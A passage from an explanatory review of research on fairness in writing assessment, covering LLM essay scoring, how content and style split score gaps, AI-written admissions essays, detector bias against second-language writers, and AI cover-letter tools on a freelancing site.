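Better essays lost more marks on average. Among the weakest quarter, some scores rose or fell sharply. After the program replaced 40 per cent of the eligible words with similar Spanish ones, one essay fell from 45 to 0 and another rose from 15 to 60. These are among the most extreme cases, but a nearly unchanged average does not help a student whose own essay gets a zero.

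This design avoids the problem with the TOEFL bands because the same essay appears in both versions. However, the changes are less realistic. Bilingual students do not switch languages at random points, and an essay with most of its words misspelled may no longer make its argument clearly. Meng and colleagues also did not have people grade the altered essays, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-4o was any harsher than a teacher with the same instructions.

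### Splitting a score gap into content and style

Even if graders penalise some ways of writing, that may explain only a small part of the difference in scores between groups. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) estimated how much of the gap comes from what students write and how much from how they write it. They used 20,759 essays from the same collection that Yang and colleagues used. Students who qualified for federal assistance, a sign of low family income, averaged 2.98 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the others averaged 3.65, a gap of 0.67 points.

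Content and style are hard to separate in ordinary essays because students with better arguments also tend to write better sentences. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each essay in six styles, from one full of errors to one with varied vocabulary and polished grammar. They instructed it to keep every argument and example. In the lowest version of one essay about summer projects, students "gotta do" the projects; in the highest, schools "mandate the completion" of them. GPT-4o then compared the rewrites with the originals, and the researchers discarded the small share that had changed the content.

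The method assumes that content and style add up:

score = content + style

If GPT-4o gives every essay the same six styles, the average score of an essay's rewrites is its content score plus a constant, k, that is the same for every student. Subtracting this average from the score of the original removes the content:

average of the rewrites = content + k

original − average of the rewrites = student's own style − k

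Comparing the two income groups cancels the constant, so the gap between their rewrites equals their difference in content, and the gap between the amounts left over equals their difference in style.

| Part of the gap | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.456 | 69% |
| Style | 0.173 | 26% |
| Scoring rule | 0.034 | 5% |
| Total | 0.663 | 100% |

Kunievsky and Pertusi used two statistical models to predict the scores of the rewrites, rather than having people grade them. They trained one on human-scored original essays by lower-income students and the other on those by the other students. Because the models' scores are predictions, the total differs slightly from 0.67. The "scoring rule" part is the average difference between the two models' scores for the same essays by lower-income students.

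The models accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the human scores, a good result for student essays. They may be less accurate for GPT-4o's prose, which can combine faultless grammar with a weak argument, as few student essays do.

The assumption that content and style add separately to an essay's score would be wrong if, for example, graders gave credit for a good argument only when the prose was clear. The researchers tested it by comparing how much predicted scores changed in two income groups when essays moved from one style to another. The scores rose by nearly the same amount in both groups, as the assumption implies. But this check also used predicted scores, so it can't show how people would have graded the rewrites.

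Some of what the researchers call content might also belong elsewhere. The models' inputs included facts about the student, which stay the same when GPT-4o rewrites an essay, so any effect they have on the predicted score counts as content. The rewrites keep all of a student's points, so they probably also preserve much of the difference in length between essays. Lower-income students' essays were 83 words shorter on average. The order of the argument counts as content too, although many teachers would call it style.

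The 26 per cent for style includes the effects of both confusing sentences, which should lose marks, and harmless dialect features, so it doesn't measure prejudice. The 5 per cent for the scoring rule doesn't isolate prejudice either. If graders took a mark off every essay with a double negative, the effect would count as style because the rule was the same for everyone, even if lower-income students used double negatives more often.

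### Polishing every essay

Kunievsky and Pertusi used the same method to estimate what would happen if every student had an LLM polish their essay. They had GPT-4o rewrite the essays without specifying a level. Predicted scores rose in both groups, and more for lower-income students. But when the same model scored everyone, about 0.52 points of the gap remained, so polishing removed less than a quarter of it. If only the better-off students polished their essays, the gap would grow.

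Polishing might do more for older students, because style accounted for about 30 per cent of the gap in grade 6 and 42 per cent in grade 11. Style also seemed to matter more for some topics that came without a text to read, such as distance learning, where it accounted for 45 per cent of the gap.

These estimates assume that the LLM changes only the style. Students can also ask it for arguments, examples and an outline, which would affect the part of the gap due to content, which is the larger part.

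### AI help for lower-scoring learners

*The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (Susanto, Woo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that help with content can lift the lowest marks. The study covered 90 secondary school students in Hong Kong who were learning English. All of them wrote with AI after a workshop on how to use it. In 2022, 44 students used early models such as GPT-2, which could supply only a few sentences at a time. The other 46 wrote after ChatGPT's release and could use much more capable models. Two raters, one of them an experienced English teacher, marked the writing for content, language and organisation.

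The researchers ranked the students in each group by their marks. The top 30 did about equally well with either generation of models. Among lower-ranked students, those with the newer models scored much higher than those of the same rank with the older ones, and at some ranks almost twice as high. The improvement was largest for content, followed by organisation and then language. These students may have had ideas that they could not develop in English, in which case an LLM that only corrected grammar would have helped them less.

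However, the study doesn't establish that the newer models caused the improvement. The first group wrote stories and the second wrote feature articles, and students were not randomly assigned to the groups. The study also ranked students by the marks on their AI-assisted texts, so those it calls "lower-performing" may or may not have been weak writers without AI.

The students whose compositions contained a larger share of AI-written text tended to score lower. This doesn't prove that AI text lowered their marks, since weaker writers may have relied on it more.

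With the newer models, standard readability formulas, which measure such things as word and sentence length, gave similar results for students with high, middling and low marks. The human raters, who read for content and organisation, could still tell these groups apart. In this small study, then, sophisticated vocabulary and long sentences were no longer a useful sign of good writing.

Susanto and colleagues warn that higher marks may mask students' true ability, and they recommend that teachers check how students wrote a text as well as how good it is. Students could still use AI for practice under this advice, and they might learn from seeing a better version of their own idea. The same help is harder to defend in an exam meant to measure their English.

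### Closing a gap without measuring ability

Polishing can remove a score gap between groups while making the scores less accurate measures of ability. In an invented example, groups A and B each have three writers, with abilities of 3, 4 and 5. The grader takes one point off each group B writer's score for harmless dialect features. After polishing, the scores depend partly on ability and partly on how well each writer used the tool.

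| Writer | Ability | Unaided score | Polished score | Unaided score, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| A2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| A3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| B2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| B3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Gap between groups | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with ability | – | 0.85 | 0.43 | 1 |

The unaided scores are unfair to group B. Polishing completely closes the gap between the groups, but the correlation between score and ability falls from 0.85 to 0.43. If a course admits everyone with a 5, B1 gets in but B2, who is the better writer without help, does not. Removing the penalty also closes the gap completely, and it makes the scores match ability exactly.

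Auditors who compared only the groups' average scores would judge the last two columns equally fair. To tell the columns apart, they would also need a sample of each student's unaided writing.

The right measure also depends on what the test is meant to assess. The example assumes that the course is meant to assess how well people write by themselves, as an English test usually is. In a history exam, differences in English can obscure what students know about history, so removing those differences by polishing could make the marks more accurate. An employer whose staff all write with AI might prefer the polished scores, since skill with the tool is part of the job. The objection to polishing is strongest when a score is presented as a measure of unaided writing but isn't one.

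### Scorers and AI-written essays

If graders favour LLM prose, a student who writes without an LLM can get a lower grade for an equally good essay. Oketch and colleagues had LLMs answer the same questions as people, then had LLMs score both sets of answers. The table gives some of the average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Essays by | Scored by GPT-4 | Scored by GPT-4o | Scored by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
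| People | 0.536 | 0.472 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4 | 0.702 | 0.638 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 0.787 | 0.696 | 0.675 |
| Llama 3 | 0.776 | 0.708 | 0.702 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.656 | 0.669 | 0.484 |

With one exception, the scorers gave every LLM's essays higher average marks than the human essays. But the human writers were school students and learners of English, so the LLMs' essays may have been better. No human scored the LLMs' essays, so the study can't show whether the higher marks reflect quality or bias. The scorers didn't always give their own essays the highest marks; GPT-4 gave higher marks to essays by GPT-4o and Llama 3.

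In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) had ten LLMs write 200 essays each in answer to two questions from the GRE, a US test for applicants to graduate school. Professional GRE graders, who did not know that an LLM had written any of the essays, scored them from 0 to 6. So did e-rater, the automated system that the GRE uses alongside human graders.

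The graders gave GPT-4o's essays an average of 4.67, and e-rater gave them 5.32. Google's Gemini averaged 4.78 from the graders and 5.08 from e-rater. E-rater scored the essays of all ten LLMs higher than the graders did, including those by the first version of Llama, which were often poor. The graders gave Llama's essays an average of 1.82, while e-rater gave them 4.04.

E-rater scores an essay from features such as the number of grammatical errors, word length, and the number and length of the essay's parts. It is not an LLM, so it has no prose style of its own that could bias its scores. In essays by people, doing well on these features usually goes with good reasoning, and e-rater's scores generally agree well with those of human graders. LLMs can produce clean sentences and long words without good reasoning, so the features are not a reliable guide to the reasoning in LLM-written essays.

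Human graders might rate an unaided student's essay as highly as one by GPT-4o. If e-rater's score for the student's essay matches the human score, it will be about 0.65 points lower than e-rater's score for GPT-4o's essay. The student's own score is not reduced, but the student falls behind when a university ranks applicants by score. The GRE's human graders provide some protection against this, which a school relying only on a similar automated system would lack.

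## Studies of admissions decisions and AI detection

Automated scorers often give high marks to LLM-written essays, but people who read applications may react differently, especially where the rules forbid AI. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, by Isley, Gaebler and Goel, examines this in 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Applicants wrote at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words each and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation. From 2023, the statement also ruled out generative AI.

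### AI use and essay quality

The researchers ran every essay through GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, and counted only those it labelled "AI written" with high confidence. The label includes human drafts that an AI has rewritten, so some of these applicants may have written a full draft themselves and then used AI to polish it.

GPTZero flagged at least one essay from about 1 per cent of applicants who applied before ChatGPT's release. The share rose to 22 per cent in 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and 56 per cent in 2025. The 2025 share was 69.3 per cent for international applicants and 38.6 per cent for domestic ones.

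To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-5-mini grade each essay on seven criteria. Three were mechanical (grammar, style and clarity) and four concerned substance, such as evidence of leadership. Five admissions officers rated a sample of the essays, and the researchers weighted the criteria so that the combined score matched the officers' ratings as closely as possible. The resulting correlation was 0.70.

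Writing quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mostly because of better mechanics. By 2025 the gain in mechanics was about twice as large for international applicants as for domestic ones, even after the researchers accounted for differences in the rest of the applications. Some scores for substance had started rising before ChatGPT, so AI is a less convincing explanation for those increases.

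### The admissions penalty

Despite these gains, the programme admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often. The table shows the estimated change in an applicant's chance of admission in 2023 and 2024. The last column multiplies this change by 2.32, the average number of AI-written essays per applicant among those who submitted any.

| What the estimate accounts for | Per AI-written essay | For a typical AI user |
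|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −7.7 points | −17.9 points |
| The rest of the application | −1.5 points | −3.5 points |
| The rest of the application and essay quality | −2.6 points | −6.0 points |

For the second and third rows, the researchers used double machine learning. One model predicted how many AI-written essays an applicant would submit, based on about 400 facts such as grades, test scores, work experience and the strength of recommendation letters. Another predicted whether the applicant would get in. The researchers then checked whether applicants who submitted more AI-written essays than predicted also had worse results than predicted.

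The 1.5-point estimate includes any benefit from the better writing that AI provides, which offsets part of the penalty for AI style. The 2.6-point estimate is larger because it removes that benefit by comparing essays that GPT-5-mini graded as equal in quality, so it comes closer to the penalty for the style itself. But if GPT-5-mini overrates prose by other LLMs, the AI-written essays were weaker than their grades suggest, and some of the 2.6 points reflects poor writing.

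A loss of 3.5 percentage points is substantial in a competitive programme. An applicant with a 20 per cent chance of admission would lose about a sixth of that chance.

Some of the estimated penalty could still come from differences between the applicants. Accounting for the rest of the application removed four fifths of the original gap, and facts missing from the data might explain part of what remains. For example, people with little interest in the programme might be more likely both to use AI and to give vague answers. The estimate could also be too low, because GPTZero probably missed some AI users, who would then be counted as non-users.

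The evidence also covers a short period. The estimate for 2023 alone was not statistically significant, and the researchers excluded the 2025 decisions because the programme had overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results.

Because AI was banned, individual readers may have marked down applicants they suspected of using it, even though the admissions office did not run essays through a detector or systematically punish violations. A programme that allows AI might penalise the same essays less, or not at all.

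### Admissions officers' suspicions

Readers can penalise AI use only if they think they recognise it, so the five officers also rated how likely it was that AI had written each essay. GPTZero had classified 50 of the essays as AI-written and 50 as human-written, and the applicants had similar records. Four officers rated all 100 essays and one rated 60.

The officers' accuracy, measured by the area under the curve (AUC), was 0.70. This is the probability that an officer gives a randomly chosen AI-written essay a higher AI rating than a randomly chosen human-written one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1.

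GPTZero's result matched the officers' judgement for 67.8 per cent of the essays they thought were more likely AI than human, and for 70.4 per cent of those they thought were more likely human. These figures imply that the officers suspected about 72 per cent of the AI-written essays and 33 per cent of the human ones.

Such a high rate of false suspicion would matter more in a real pool of applicants, where fewer essays come from AI. In 2024, GPTZero flagged 22 per cent of essays. If officers had judged that year's essays by the same standard, about six in ten of the essays they suspected would have been written by people. Officers may suspect fewer essays in ordinary reading, because nobody asks them to look for AI.

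Officers also gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected of using AI. Each step towards "very likely AI" on the six-point scale was associated with a drop of about 0.11 points in the quality rating, after the researchers accounted for GPT-5-mini's quality score and facts about the applicant. Once they also accounted for suspicion, GPTZero's classification of the essay made no detectable difference to the rating. An applicant who writes without AI but sounds like it could therefore be marked down as much as one who breaks the rule.

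The direction of cause is uncertain, however. Finding an essay dull may have led an officer to guess that AI wrote it. Quality ratings dropped most sharply for essays rated "very likely AI", but only 22 of the 460 ratings were in that category.

### International applicants and second-language writers

The researchers did not estimate the admissions penalty separately for international and domestic applicants. They controlled for nationality, but that does not show whether the penalty was larger for one group. The test with admissions officers did not estimate it separately for the two groups either.

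The same penalty for each AI user would still lower international applicants' scores more as a group, because more of them use AI. At the 2025 rates of use, a loss of 3.5 points per AI user would average 2.4 points across all international applicants and 1.4 across domestic ones. But international applicants also gain more in writing quality, which could offset more of their penalty, so the net effect could be worse or better for them than for domestic applicants.

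Nationality is also an imperfect guide to first language. The gap in AI use between international and domestic applicants was larger than the gap between those who submitted English test scores and those who didn't, so language probably explains only part of it. AI use also varied little with GRE verbal scores, so the applicants who used AI were not mainly those with weak English.

L2 writers still face an awkward choice. They risk losing marks for grammar and style if they write without AI, but using it breaks the rule and may make readers suspicious. As with essay marks, whether a ban makes sense depends on what the essays are meant to show. This programme already required English test scores from applicants who had not attended an English-language university. If readers mainly want to learn about an applicant's motives and experience, help with grammar need not obscure them, although a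 full AI rewrite might.

Income may matter as well as language. Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, compared AI use in college admissions essays across socioeconomic groups. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) reports that the language of essays at a selective college became more alike after 2022. Alvero and colleagues' classifier results suggest that AI may make low-income students' essays resemble those of applicants with college-educated parents, but this would help them little if readers recognise the AI and object to it.

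### The 2023 finding on detector bias

Institutions that don't trust their readers to recognise AI may turn to detectors, which can also make unfair mistakes. In the best-known study, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written TOEFL essays from a Chinese educational forum and 88 essays by US eighth graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61 per cent of the TOEFL essays as AI-generated, compared with about 5 per cent of the American ones. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

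The likely cause is perplexity, a measure of how hard a text's words are for a language model to predict. LLMs tend to choose likely words, so many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI. Learners with a limited vocabulary also rely on common words and familiar phrases, such as "plays an important role in society", which a model can easily predict even when a person wrote them.

Liang and colleagues tested this explanation by having ChatGPT replace words in the TOEFL essays with ones a native speaker might choose. Perplexity rose, and the average share of essays flagged fell from 61 to 12 per cent. A fall after editing by an AI is hard to explain unless the detectors were responding to word choice. When ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the share flagged rose from 5 to 57 per cent. That result is weaker evidence, because the detectors may have been correctly detecting ChatGPT's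 edits.

Grammar mistakes should make a detector that flags low perplexity less likely to mistake a learner's writing for AI text. A language model gives a phrase such as "most of learners searches online method" a low probability, which raises the text's perplexity. The writers most at risk from this kind of detector may therefore be those who write correct English with a small vocabulary, and correcting a learner's errors could make a false accusation more likely.

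The comparison was small, and the writers of the TOEFL and American essays differed in age and schooling as well as first language. They also answered different questions. Most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) argued that the evidence did not yet establish a bias, although perplexity made one plausible.

### Later tests of detectors

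Some later tests have found little or no gap. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) cites two studies of a large sample of GRE essays, which showed that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native writers. Jiang, who led that work, reports accuracy close to 100 per cent. Hao and Jiang both work for ETS, which runs the GRE, but there is also a good technical reason for the difference. A testing organisation has many real answers to the same questions, including answers by L2 writers, so it can train its detector to recognise human L2 writing in that test.

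That advantage doesn't apply in every classroom, and it may not last. Hao trained detectors on essays by several OpenAI models. Detectors trained on earlier models were generally poor at recognising essays by o4-mini and GPT-5, but one trained on essays by all the models worked well on each. Developers therefore have to retrain detectors as new models appear, and would need to check for unequal errors each time. Hao also warns that detectors do poorly on short texts and on essays that people and AI wrote together.

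Text length may explain some of the disagreement. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts below its recommended minimum of 300 words.

The admissions study is a useful test because its early essays predate ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who took the TOEFL or a similar test, more often than others. But GPTZero wrongly flagged only a few dozen people in total, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. Unlike many learners, the applicants also had time to revise their essays and were good enough at English to apply for a master's degree.

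A detector's error rate also depends on which labels an institution acts on. The table shows the percentage of applicants in the admissions study with at least one flagged essay in the three years before AI use was plausible. The 2022 deadline was one day after ChatGPT's release. Pangram is another commercial detector.

| What counts as AI use | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero: "AI", high confidence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
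| GPTZero: "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% |
| Pangram: "AI" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Pangram: "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% |

A university that treated "mixed" as proof of AI use would have wrongly accused up to 12 per cent of these applicants. The label is meant for partial AI use, such as a light edit, so the detectors are least reliable for the kind of help that many second-language writers want.

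Free detectors vary even more. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on non-native writers' manuscripts from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. On texts from before ChatGPT, false-positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, partly because the study applied the same cut-off to every detector instead of adjusting it for each one. The test also included no AI-written texts, so a detector that never flagged anything would have looked perfect.

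The more informative part of the study compares each manuscript before and after a human editor corrected it. Editing raised one detector's false-positive rate from 25 to 32 per cent and lowered another's from 17 to 8. (The paper's tables differ slightly on the size of these changes, but not on their direction.) Detectors that only measure how predictable the words are gave slightly higher AI scores after editing, and heavier edits produced larger increases. This fits the idea that removing a learner's errors makes a text more predictable. The study included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show whether any of the detectors treats learners and native speakers differently.

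The 2023 result is good evidence that seven early detectors were biased, but it doesn't show that current commercial detectors share the bias. The commercial detectors' low average error rates don't rule out bias for beginners, short answers or lightly edited text.

### Cover letters and hiring

AI can also hurt applicants whom nobody suspects of using it, if employers stop rewarding a kind of writing that used to take effort. Cui, Dias and Ye (*Signaling in the Age of AI*, 2025) studied this on Freelancer.com, a site where people around the world apply for short online jobs. On 19 April 2023, the site gave workers on its higher membership plans a tool that writes a cover letter for a particular job with one click. Employers could not see who had used it.

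The researchers analysed 5.8 million applications over eight months. They measured how closely each letter was tailored to the job by counting the keywords it shared with the job post, giving more weight to rarer words. They then compared how tailoring changed among workers with and without access to the tool. Access increased tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool increased it by about 1.3. Workers whose earlier letters were least tailored gained the most.

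After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52 per cent. It fell even for workers who tailored their letters without the tool. Employers seem to have relied more on work history, since the correlation between hearing back and a worker's reputation score on the site rose by 22 per cent. This may favour established workers over newcomers.

It is less certain that the tool caused these changes in correlation than that it caused the increase in tailoring, because every employer on the site was exposed to the new letters, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. GPT-4, released a month before the tool, could also have contributed. But the drop appeared within a month of the tool's launch, and it was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar jobs and knew what letters used to look like.

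Employers can lose information about applicants' effort even when letters do not become more uniform. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) had an LLM score applications for coding jobs on the same site from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they were tailored to the job. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 3.0 before ChatGPT to 4.6 in 2024, probably because some workers used AI and others did not. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application produced more tailored letters, but among letters written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored.

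Before ChatGPT, a letter one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances as much as asking for about $26 less, on jobs that mostly paid between $30 and $250. By 2024, it helped only as much as asking for about $15 less. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing about ability from letters. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. This is an extreme case, since employers in 2024 still gave letters some weight. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages after the tool's launch, but the same number of jobs could have gone to different people.

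Neither study measured dialect or traces of a first language. Galdin and Silbert did score letters for clear and mostly grammatical English, but only as one of four general criteria, alongside five for tailoring. Before ChatGPT, employers paid more for tailoring but showed no detectable preference for letters that did better on the general criteria. So in this market for coders, removing the signs of a second language probably deprived employers of little useful information, though it could deprive an employer hiring a copywriter of much more.
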